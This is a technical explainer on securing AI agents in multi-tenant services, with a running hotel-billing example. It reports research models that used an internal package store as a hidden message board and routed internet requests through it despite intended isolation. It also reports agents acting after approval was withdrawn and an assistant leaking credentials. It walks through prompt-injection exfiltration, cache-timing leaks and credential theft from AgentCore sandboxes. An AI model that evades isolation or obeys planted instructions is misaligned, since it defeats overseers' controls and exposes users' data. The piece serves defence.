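Agents can also expose data to each other through the machine that runs their code. When a customer hosts AgentCore agents on servers in its own account, AWS gives each session a separate server. Agents in the same session share its files. Running them as separate processes does not create a security boundary between them, and neither does running them in containers, which package a program with the software it needs and give it a restricted view of the machine. Agents that must not see each other's data therefore need separate sessions.

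Different sessions may still have access to the same internal service. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, by Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research (8 September 2026), reports a case in ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in containers that have no direct internet access, so OpenAI let them download any extra software packages the code might need from an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact one another, but they could all contact the store.

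Artifactory lets its users attach *properties*, which are short name-value pairs, to the items it holds. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials inside each container gave both read and write access to some of these properties. Check Point wrote a test property from one account and read it from another. The sender could split larger amounts of data across several properties for the receiver to reassemble, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

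To use this channel against someone, an attacker first had to get an instruction into that person's ChatGPT session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration. The instruction told ChatGPT to look for commands in the package store.

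The attack then needed only an ordinary message from the victim. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the message and, in the same turn, read the attacker's command, fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result in the store. The attacker's own session then collected it. The only sign in the victim's conversation was a small "Talked to Gmail" notice beside the answer, according to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*.

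The attack depended on the planted instruction, the services the victim had connected and the permissions they had granted, so an attacker couldn't just pick an account and read its mail. The channel had closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed to the researchers that it had decommissioned the Artifactory installation.

Agents have also found this kind of channel without an outside attacker. IlSoftware.it cites OpenAI's August 2026 account of its internal security evaluations, in which research models were supposed to have limited contact with one another. The models found they could write files to an internal Artifactory package store and used it as a message board. Later they got Artifactory to make internet requests for them. They exploited different flaws from the one Check Point found, but in both cases supposedly separate environments shared a service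 that accepted writes.

Code that installs packages rarely needs to write to the package store. Read-only credentials would have blocked the channel Check Point demonstrated. Where agents do need to write, such as to a shared file store or job queue, each tenant needs its own area, and the service needs to check the tenant's identity on each read and write. It is easy to repeat Check Point's basic test on every internal service by writing something from one tenant's sandbox and trying to read it from another's.

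### The model server's cache

Tenants may also share the servers that run the language model. A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first word, and many servers keep the intermediate results for a while in a *prompt cache*. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results and answers sooner.

When all tenants share this cache, response times can reveal something about other tenants' prompts. An attacker sends a guess, such as a standard invoice heading with the airline's name in it, and measures how long the first word of the response takes to arrive. An unusually quick response suggests somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker never receives the other prompt and needs repeated measurements to rule out ordinary network delays. Because the attacker has to guess the text, predictable text is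 at more risk than a long, original email.

The server can keep stored results from exposing one tenant's data to another tenant's agent by reusing them only within one tenant. It then has to process the operator's system prompt separately for each tenant, which takes a lot of compute if the prompt is long. Sharing the results for the system prompt alone would avoid most of that extra compute, provided the prompt contains no customer's data.

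A cache of finished answers is more dangerous, because it can give one tenant's answer to another. If the service stores answers under the wording of the question alone, a hotel that asks what the airline owes could receive another hotel's figure. The key for each stored answer has to include the tenant.

### Flaws in the control plane

An attacker who takes over the control plane, which sets up the agents, may not need any of these routes. On 4 August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed three flaws in Paperclip, an open-source control plane for companies staffed by AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* explains how the most serious flaw, which has the maximum severity score of 10, let an unauthenticated attacker run commands on the server.

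Paperclip let anyone register without confirming an email address. A new user could request a powerful access key and then approve their own request. Only administrators could create a company directly, but anyone with this key could import one. The import could include an agent set up to run a command the attacker chose. When the attacker woke the agent, the command ran with the server's privileges. On a server that hosts several companies, the attacker could probably reach all of their data.

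Another flaw, scored 8.3, left several web addresses in the control plane without an access check, which exposed status data and agent documentation. The third, scored 9.6, affected Paperclip's local mode, which treated any request from the developer's machine as an administrator's. A malicious web page could make the developer's browser send such requests.

Paperclip has since fixed all three. Importing a new company now requires administrator rights, as creating one already did. Engineers who build a control plane should look for every route to the same result and put the same check on each. The person who requests a powerful key should not be the one who approves it.

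### Choosing how far to separate tenants

A service can give tenants separate machines, put each task in a separate session, or let several agents share one machine. None of these choices separates tenants' data in the database, the internal services or the model server's cache, so each of those needs its own controls.

| Arrangement | What can still go wrong between sandboxes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
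| A separate machine and cloud identity for each tenant | A request goes out under the wrong identity | Idle machines, and more permissions to maintain |
| A separate microVM session for each task, opened through one shared identity | The customer's software sends a user into someone else's session | Code that ties every session to its user |
| Several agents on one machine | Any agent reads the others' files and credentials | Little extra computing, but all the agents must trust one another |

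For the billing run, a separate session with a token limited to one hotel is a reasonable minimum, provided the hotel company's software derives the session identifier from the manager's login. For high-security deployments, AWS also recommends giving each user or tenant group its own cloud identity, so that AWS's permission system limits which agents each identity can invoke. A shared machine is suitable only for agents that work for the same hotel and need the same permissions.

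Separate identities also make a breach easier to detect. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services, records the caller's identity and the session identifier in the same entry. The hotel company can search it for a caller who entered a session that a different caller created. If the company's software uses one identity for everybody, all the entries show the same caller and the search finds nothing.

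The forgeries in the hotel trials show that logs can be misleading. Baig and colleagues first looked for agents that used a different scope file from the one they had received, which caught 5 of the 12. The other 7 had altered their own file, and the researchers found them only by checking which hotel was in force at each call. Some agents also borrowed the session file of a neighbouring run, and their calls were then attributed in the log to the file's owner. As a result, one Claude run appeared to have obeyed an injection when another agent had made the call.

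The hotel system's production log records which tables a query touched but not which filter applied, so if a manager has access to several hotels, a query for the wrong one looks the same as a correct one. For the billing run, the log should record the hotel the manager chose, the scope in force at each call and the owner of the rows returned. The system should raise an alert if any row belongs to a different hotel, or if a sandbox writes properties to the package store, which installing software doesn't require.

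## Keeping permissions current during long runs

A token limited to one hotel keeps the billing agent out of the other 19. But the manager may lose access to that hotel during a six-hour job, and the agent's permission would then be out of date.

### How a permission goes stale

The finance manager may leave the company or change roles. The task may end before its token expires. Data can become more sensitive during a run, for example when a guest's booking becomes evidence in a court case. The agent may still hold an approval from last month's billing run. It may also have given part of the work to a *sub-agent*, a second agent with its own copy of the permission, or queued a charge for another program to send later.

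In all these cases, the service checked the permission correctly, but the permission changed before the agent acted. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In an ordinary program, the gap between the check and the action usually lasts a fraction of a second, but an agent may read an approval, plan, wait for a sub-agent and act hours later.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents a benchmark of 66 tasks for this flaw in agents. Combining three countermeasures (rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of resources, and fusing tools) cut the share of executed runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%.

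The flaw also occurs in released products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories for the agents OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, covering flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script even if someone had rewritten it since the approval. In the other 12, the agent ran something the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the approval screen left out. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the flaw is elsewhere.

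Checking that the target is unchanged does not detect a withdrawn permission. If the manager withdraws approval for a charge, the airline's invoice stays the same, so a check that compares it with the version the agent read will pass, and the charge will go through without anyone's authority.

### How often to check

Suppose the billing run starts at 0:00 with access tokens that last one hour, and the company withdraws the manager's access at 1:10. The agent charges the airline at 1:30, the building firm at 3:00 and the conference organiser at 5:00.

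| When the service checks the manager's access | Unauthorized action after 1:10 | Charges that go through |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | 4 hours 50 minutes | All three |
| At each token renewal | Up to 50 minutes, until 2:00 | The airline's |
| At each side effect | Only requests already in flight | None |

The 50-minute figure holds only if the identity provider rechecks the manager's access at each renewal. If it renews the token based only on the original login, the agent can keep charging until the run ends.

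A 15-minute token would have expired at 1:15, reducing the exposure to five minutes. The exposure is at most the token's lifetime, and averages about half that if withdrawals come at random times. A short lifetime also limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. But the run needs 24 tokens instead of six, and an outage at the identity provider will stop it within 15 minutes.

With a check at each side effect, the token's lifetime matters much less. The only unauthorized charge still possible would be one that had passed the check and was on its way to the processor at 1:10. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, also favours an authorization decision at every tool call over a broad credential granted at the start.

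### Remembered approvals

Many agents store a user's approval so they don't have to ask again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, call the permission that survives *residual authority*. They read the source code of eight coding agents to find out what each stores, then confirmed the results by running the agents' own permission checks.

| Agent | What it stores | What the stored entry is matched on |
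|---|---|---|
| Codex | Rule allowing an action | The opening words of the command |
| Gemini CLI | Rule allowing an action | The name of the program |
| Goose | Rule allowing an action | The name of the tool |
| OpenCode | Rule allowing an action, within one project | The exact command |
| Cline | Configuration | A setting for each capability |
| Continue | Configuration | A policy for each tool |
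| OpenHands | Approval for the current conversation | No reusable rule |
| Aider | Rule refusing an action | The prompt it asked |

The first four keep approvals that later tasks can use. If a Gemini CLI user permanently approves a command that changes the access settings of one file, the agent stores only the program's name, `chmod`, and can then change the access settings of other files without asking. Codex stores more of the command but doesn't record the task, the project or the reason for the approval.

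Such permissions can build up quickly. Zhang and colleagues took actions that would have needed approval at the start and counted how many could run without an approval prompt after a series of harmless tasks. Under Goose's rules, all of them could run this way after one task. Under Gemini CLI's rules, the share was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. The share reached only 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode.

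To measure how this helps an attacker, Zhang and colleagues used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders try to steer an agent through text. They wrapped the benchmark's tools in an imitation of the agents' permission rules and tested six models, each with 0 to 64 earlier tasks. They chose those earlier tasks in advance, without checking whether the resulting approvals would help the attack.

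No attack succeeded when there were no earlier approvals. After 64 tasks, with approvals stored by tool name, attacks succeeded in 35.1% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 27.9% for GPT-4.1, 23.7% for Qwen3-14B and 11.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate was 0.4% for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which attempted a harmful action in only one case.

Harmful actions increased because the permission check, which stopped every attempt at the start, let through at least 98% of them by the end. The models had not become more willing to cause harm. GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 37% of cases without earlier approvals and 41% with approvals from 64 earlier tasks, while Gemini's attempts fell from 90% to 48%. The starting rate was zero partly because the test blocked any action that needed a new approval. A real user might have approved some of these actions, so the increase of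 35.1 percentage points applies to a user who would have refused every time.

Narrower approvals helped a great deal. The ranges below cover the four models for which attacks succeeded more than occasionally, after 64 tasks.

| What an earlier approval covers | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Any later use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same tool within a wider group, such as one email domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
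| The same tool and the same recipient, file or account | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Nothing outside the current task | 0% |

The researchers also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose directly on 55 cases drawn from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In each case, the approved command stayed the same, but something it relied on had changed, such as a software library or the contents of a script. They ran each case five times with earlier approvals and five times without. The earlier approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. Goose was affected most and Codex least, which is consistent with how narrowly each tool matches approvals.

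Zhang and colleagues chose the 55 cases from 133 candidates because a change in the surroundings demonstrably altered what the command did, so the average does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that matching the command exactly is not enough when the command's effect depends on something else.

Approvals that end with the task are better for the billing run. The manager must approve a familiar charge again next month, but that is a small burden for a monthly job. It would be a much larger burden for a developer who runs the same test command 50 times a day.

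A service can also end a permission partway through a task. Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that gives a coding agent access to a file for one step and withdraws it when a trusted event, such as a passed test, ends that step. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its step had ended. A comparison system that issued the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all 10, and both systems completed the same tasks. PORTICO handled one request at a time in these trials. If calls run concurrently, the monitor has to check the permission again immediately before each side effect.

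### Approvals for one exact action

European payment rules require the code that authorizes a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its gateway, ASU, turns each tool call into a standard description that includes every argument. The gateway builds the approval screen from that description, and the user's phone signs a hash of the description. The gateway then executes only the stored description. Each approval expires and can be used only once.

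In the billing run, an approval to charge the airline €9,000 for one invoice could not be used to charge it for a different invoice or amount. It also could not be used to charge for the same invoice again next month, as long as the record of used approvals survives a restore from backup.

Across 27,108 scripted trials and 609 AgentDojo attack pairs, ASU stopped every attempt to substitute another action, replay an approval or use one beyond its terms. Approvals without ASU's binding allowed every attempt. Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent frameworks. Code or stored history could change what ran after approval in four of the eight frameworks where they could measure this.

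What the approval screen shows matters as much as the signature. In one test, an agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but added a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 language models standing in for the approver approved the email when the screen showed the agent's own description, and all 15 rejected it when the gateway built the screen from the actual call. Across all the attacks, the gateway's screen raised the share caught from 30% to 98%, but the models also rejected 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a fault in the test material. No people took part, so the test did not measure how often a busy finance manager would notice the extra recipient.

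An approval request can also go stale while it waits for an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends withdrawing all of a run's open requests when the run is stopped, so that a late click has no effect. Four of the five harnesses tested in the paper wait indefinitely for an answer.

### Checking at the moment of effect

A service can use a version number to invalidate old decisions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) raises the number by one whenever an agent's permissions change and attaches the current number to each decision. In his example, a trading agent receives permission for an order under version 41. While the order is in a queue, the agent's trading limit shrinks, which raises the version to 42. The last check before the order leaves rejects it because its permission is from version 41. Shajari has tested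 this only with a simulated broker.

In the billing run, withdrawing permission at 1:10 would raise the number and invalidate every pending charge. The proxy that holds the card token has to read the current number at each charge.

Santos-Grueiro sets out in more detail what the check must establish. Under his rule, *commit-time authorization*, a side effect $c$ may take place only if a single justification $J$ meets five conditions at that moment:

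$$\exists J:\ \text{Live}(J,c)\land\text{Current}(J)\land\text{Ready}(J)\land\text{Bound}(J,c)\land\text{Eligible}(J)$$

A charge to the airline requires that the manager's approval still stands, the facts behind it (such as the invoice and the management contract) are current, and any earlier steps it depends on are complete. The request must also match the approved customer, amount and invoice, and the run must not have been cancelled.

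All five conditions have to hold for the same justification. Suppose the manager approves a charge against version 7 of an invoice. A clerk then corrects the invoice, creating version 8. The manager approves the charge again, then withdraws the new approval but forgets to withdraw the old one. A service that checks the conditions separately will find an approval from version 7 that still stands and a record from version 8 that matches the current invoice. It will send the charge, although no valid approval covers the corrected invoice. Santos-Grueiro had to construct such cases himself, and none of the 17 advisories involves one.

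The check and the write must also happen in one indivisible step, or the facts the check relied on can change between them. Santos-Grueiro compared several defences on three small test systems with 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized actions. Checking the target again shortly before the write still let nine unauthorized actions through. A check inside the write itself let none through, and all 12 authorized actions succeeded.

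The billing run can't fully achieve this, because the card processor has no access to the hotel company's approvals. For systems with separate owners, Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, uses a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues the reservation, and the receiving system uses it up as it makes the change. If the approval is withdrawn, the reservation still works until it expires, so its lifetime limits how long a withdrawn approval can still be used. With a lifetime of 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69% of test actions on separate records finished in time. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. An ordinary card processor probably won't accept reservations, so the card proxy would have to use up the reservation just before it sends the charge.

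Santos-Grueiro also tested whether a model can do this work. The system prompt told five models to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the approval or another required fact changed. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change when only the model could have prevented it.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for looking up the status |
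|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The stronger models nearly always obeyed once they received a notice, so notices are worth sending. But only GPT-5.6 Sol consistently used the lookup tool, and permission can be withdrawn after the model reads its last notice. When the receiving service checked permissions, it allowed no unauthorized changes, which follows from the design because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

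Strict checks also refuse legitimate work. All five models sometimes grouped two human-approved changes against the same version of a record, so the first change raised the version number and the service refused the second. In another test, the services used one counter for everything, and nine harmless actions failed because something unrelated had changed. All nine succeeded when each check covered only the facts relevant to its action. The card proxy should therefore track the airline's invoice separately from the building firm's.

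### Sub-agents, queues and cancelled runs

Stopping the agent may not stop the work it has started. Suppose the billing agent puts the building firm's charge in a queue at 1:05 for another program to send at 3:00. At 1:10 the company cancels the run and revokes the agent's token. If the other program has its own credential, it can still send the charge.

The protocols that connect agents don't guarantee that cancelling work will stop it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several frameworks and protocols. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, an attempt to cancel may fail.

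In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevents side effects after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In five of them, if an agent requests two actions in the same step and only one needs approval, the framework pauses that action but may carry out the other. A person who rejects the step may then find that the other action has already happened. With real models, this occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that could provoke it. It didn't occur on more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that every side effect must pass through. Provided nothing bypassed it, the gate blocked all the measured violations, and it added about a millisecond per change.

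*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated to it, with a new check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, delay or retry. Another approach makes a sub-agent's credential depend on a regular signal from its parent. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), this limits how long a sub-agent can continue after its parent has stopped. As with any short-lived token, the sub-agent can still act until the next signal is due.

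With these measures alone, an operator can't tell when withdrawn authority has stopped having new effects. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls this *root-scoped quiescence*, the point at which no remaining task, message or credential can cause a new side effect under the authority that the company has withdrawn. In the paper's method, the service first makes a *cut*, after which it issues nothing further under the old authority. Each system that can cause a side effect then sets up a *fence*, after which it rejects all work under that authority. The service also has to account for anything a system accepted before its fence was in place, including messages in transit between systems.

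A local test suite shows why both the cut and the fence are necessary. In both cases where the test only cancelled the task, a late action went through. It also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. The receiving system rejected the action in both cases with a cut and a fence, and in two further cases that involved a restart and an out-of-date process. Zhu and Wang ran all 17 cases in the suite on their own software, without any outside provider.

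The method gives one of three answers: the old authority can have no further effects, it still can, or the service can't determine which. The third answer is likely to be common. If the card processor offers no way to look up pending payments, the hotel company has to treat the charge as unresolved, however long it waits.

Withdrawing too much is also a mistake. A reporting agent may work for both the finance manager and the hotel's owner. *VERA* (2026) therefore removes only the link between the agent and the person who has lost access, and the agent stays active if somebody else's authority still supports it. Zhu and Wang add that work begun for the manager may continue only after a new decision ties it to the owner's authority. Otherwise the manager's unfinished jobs would carry on under the owner's name.

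### Approval fatigue and half-finished runs

Software can check a permission at every side effect without asking a person each time. It can find out whether the manager still has access, whether the contract is in force and whether an invoice has changed. A person is needed only to approve something new.

People stop reading permission requests when a service sends too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work on files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, which some users had allowed to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue. A service shouldn't treat a long record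 of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this silently widens what the agent may do, which is how the residual authority in the coding agents arose. An attacker can also create fatigue on purpose by flooding the user with requests. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven frameworks, and none of them limits such floods within a run. ASU does limit them, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

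The billing agent can avoid most of this by calculating all three amounts first, then showing the manager one screen with the customers, invoices and sums. Each line becomes a separate single-use approval, and a later change to one amount requires a new approval for that line only. If the charges follow within minutes, the approvals also have much less time to go stale.

Some runs will still stop halfway. If the airline's charge went through at 0:50 and the manager lost access at 1:10, the other two customers remain unbilled. The harness should save the calculations and hold the remaining charges for someone with current access to approve under their own identity. The refusal must also indicate whether the model may try again. The agent can fetch an outdated invoice again and get new approval, but it must stop if a permission has been withdrawn. This matters because, according to *Let the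 Agent Do It?*, agents tend to look for another route after a refusal.

Capable models can handle losing a permission well when their instructions are clear. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents lost permission to publish software to the live system, and the release instructions named a separately approved test system as the fallback. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the fallback in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Results were more mixed when no fallback was prepared but an authorized way forward existed. Out of 42 such runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol found the way forward in 30, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen2.5-7B in 9.

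An outage at the identity provider raises a similar problem, because the service can't confirm anyone's access. Holding all payments until the provider recovers is usually safer, since a late charge is easier to correct than an unauthorized one. For reading reservations, the hotel company might accept an access check that is a few minutes old.

Withdrawing access does not remove what the agent has already read. The hotel's accounts are still in the context window at 1:10, and the task still ends with a summary email to the finance manager. If only the card proxy checks permissions, the agent will send that email even though the manager no longer works there. The mail server's proxy therefore needs to check the recipient's access before it sends anything.

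## Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

The card proxy's checks work only while no copy of the processor's key exists outside the proxy. Such a key is usually a *bearer* credential, which works for whoever presents it, so anyone with a copy can bypass the proxy and send requests directly to the processor.

### The copies one pasted key leaves

Suppose the card connection fails, and the finance manager pastes the processor's API key into the chat to get the job moving. An API key is a string that gives software access to an outside service. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) divides what can follow into five stages. The paper is by Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for storing such keys.

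| Stage | What happens | In the billing run |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a message, prompt, source file or tool configuration | The manager pastes the key |
| Propagation | The service copies the secret to other places | The key reaches logs, memory and code |
| Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse | The model quotes the key in an email to the airline |
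| Execution | Whoever has the key uses the permissions attached to it | A stranger issues refunds to their own card |
| Persistence | The key keeps working outside the original session | The refunds continue after the run has ended |

Propagation can begin before the agent has made a single charge. Copies may collect in six places:

- The model's context. The harness may send the key to the model again with every call for the rest of the run.
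- The conversation history. A harness that restarts after a crash reads the key back in.
- Execution logs, if they record the arguments of a tool call that contained the key.
- Memory and vector stores. An agent that saves notes for next month's billing may save the key with them.
- Generated code, if the model writes the key into a script.
- Error messages. A failed request can come back with the key in it, and the harness may add that message to both the context and the log.

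Deleting the manager's message would leave most of these copies in place. Kenney and colleagues argue that a builder can eliminate the first two stages by never letting a reusable key into the model's context or the sandbox. Execution and persistence need other controls, because an agent without a key can still carry out harmful actions it has permission to take.

Exposed keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, found that 64% of the secrets it first detected in 2022 were still active in 2025, according to TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked*. NHI Management Group describes a scan of about 5.6 million public GitLab repositories that found 17,430 working secrets, some dating from 2009. Both figures concern published code, not the logs or memory of agents. But agents add to the number of exposed secrets. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in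 MCP configuration files on GitHub and reported that AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at twice the human rate in 2025, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026).

### A configuration file read in ten sessions

A key can also reach the model during ordinary work. In TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file that held a GitLab access token. The same file contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

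Later the assistant worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It instead fetched all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs. These included more passwords. The assistant then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

This account comes from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring tool that observed the sessions. TechRadar names neither the company nor the assistant and describes no misuse of the passwords. The mechanism is still plausible, because the assistant needed one token and the project stored it beside several others. Moving that token to its own file would have helped with the first ten sessions but not with the search through the environment variables.

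A scanner might have caught some of this. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* (2026) describes software that checks prompts before they reach the model, and file reads and commands before the assistant executes them. Such scanners look for recognisable patterns, so they can miss a password in an unfamiliar format. They are a useful second safeguard for a service that already keeps its keys out of the model's reach.

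### Credentials inside AgentCore's sandboxes

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore puts credentials inside the sandbox by design. An agent's code often has to call other AWS services, for example to run a model or read a stored file. The customer attaches a *role* (a set of AWS permissions), and AgentCore supplies temporary credentials for that role through a *metadata service*, an address inside the microVM that programs can query. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials".

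Several groups of researchers studied the consequences, and news reports tend to merge their findings. BeyondTrust, a security company, studied how an attacker gets the credentials. Unit 42, the research group at security vendor Palo Alto Networks, examined what an attacker could do with them. Zenity Labs combined the two in a single attack that began with a chat message. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* dates an earlier report, by Sonrai Security, to September 2025.

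BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* covers four parts of the product: the hosting layer (Runtime), the managed harness, the Code Interpreter and the browser. On Runtime and the harness, anyone with one particular AWS permission could run commands as the microVM's administrator and read the role's credentials. AWS's standard full-access policy for AgentCore includes that permission. The request never went through the model, so instructions and guardrails had no effect, as with the forged tool calls in CoreBreak.

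BeyondTrust also found an attack that didn't require that permission. AgentCore's Python toolkit has a helper that installs software packages in the Code Interpreter, and a specially written package name could make it run other commands. AWS fixed this in version 1.6.1, BeyondTrust got around the fix, and AWS fixed it again in version 1.18.1. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the attack needed a vulnerable version, a way to influence the package name and a Code Interpreter with a role attached. None of this broke the isolation between microVMs.

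The damage depends on the role. Unit 42 examined the one that AWS's starter toolkit, a program for setting up agents quickly, created automatically. Its permissions applied to every resource of a given type in the customer's AWS account, where a careful administrator would have listed only the agent's own. An agent with this role could:

- read and alter the memory of every other agent;
- run code in every Code Interpreter, using whatever permissions that interpreter had;
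- download the software images of other agents and of unrelated programs;
- start any other agent, including one with higher privileges.

An attacker could exploit the memory permission only by knowing the identifier of the target's memory store, but the toolkit's software images contained that identifier. An attacker could download another agent's image, find the identifier in a file, and then read that agent's conversations or plant false ones.

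*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack by Zenity in which a single message to one publicly accessible agent could obtain its AWS credentials. Those credentials gave access to all AgentCore agents in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys. The attack used the agent's own web tool to fetch the internal address of the metadata service, according to *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of The Decoder's report. If the hotel company ran a public chatbot for guests beside the billing agent, a stranger could have used the chatbot to reach the billing agent's memory. Zenity sells security software for AgentCore, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but Unit 42's separate findings support its claim about default roles.

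| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sonrai Security reports the metadata path. BeyondTrust tells AWS that isolated Code Interpreters can still send some traffic out |
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the default roles to AWS |
| December 2025 | Zenity reports its attack to AWS |
| 28 January 2026 | AWS sends Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| February 2026 | AWS moves AgentCore to a stricter version of the metadata service |
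| Between June and the end of September 2026 | AWS narrows the default role, by Zenity's estimate |
| 28 September 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes the package-name flaws |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

The older version of the metadata service answers a plain request to the right address, which is the kind of request a web tool makes. The newer version requires the caller to first ask for a session token, using a different kind of request, and then present it. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that this greatly reduces the risk from tools that an attacker can trick into fetching an address.

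It does not stop code that can make both requests. BeyondTrust's method included the new step, and a log entry in its account shows one of its test commands running on 26 May 2026, three months after the change. Sources disagree about how far the change went. SC Media reports that AgentCore used only the newer version by February. haitmg.pl's *AgentCore 2026*, a security vendor's demonstration page, gives 14 February as the date the newer version became the default for new agents. Customers with older agents should check the setting themselves.

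AWS has treated most of these findings as configuration issues. It told Unit 42 that roles from the toolkit's automatic setup "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. According to Cornelißen, AWS does not regard Zenity's attack as a vulnerability.

AWS gave a similar answer about network isolation. In "sandbox" mode, the Code Interpreter has no network access except for DNS queries, which look up the addresses of websites. An attacker can hide stolen data in those queries. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that AWS called this intended functionality and advised customers to use a private network and a DNS filter. According to AWS's documentation, however, the metadata service works the same way in every network mode, so code running in the Code Interpreter can still read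 credentials even if a private network can block a way to send them out.

AWS's position is consistent with its published division of duties, under which customers set permissions. It is less convincing for a role that AWS's own toolkit created for people who wanted a quick start. AWS eventually narrowed the default, which limits the damage from stolen credentials in new deployments. The new default wouldn't normally change existing roles, so anyone who used the toolkit before October 2026 should inspect theirs.

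### Letting the model name a connector

A service can avoid giving the agent any keys. In Corvic's design, an administrator stores each key in a vault as part of a *connector*, a record that also contains the host the key belongs to, such as the card processor's server. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier. When the code sends a request, a trusted component outside the sandbox checks the destination and adds the key if the host matches the connector's record. The processor receives an authenticated request, and the response returns to the agent without the key. If an injected email persuades the model to send the same request to an attacker's server, the component does not add the key.

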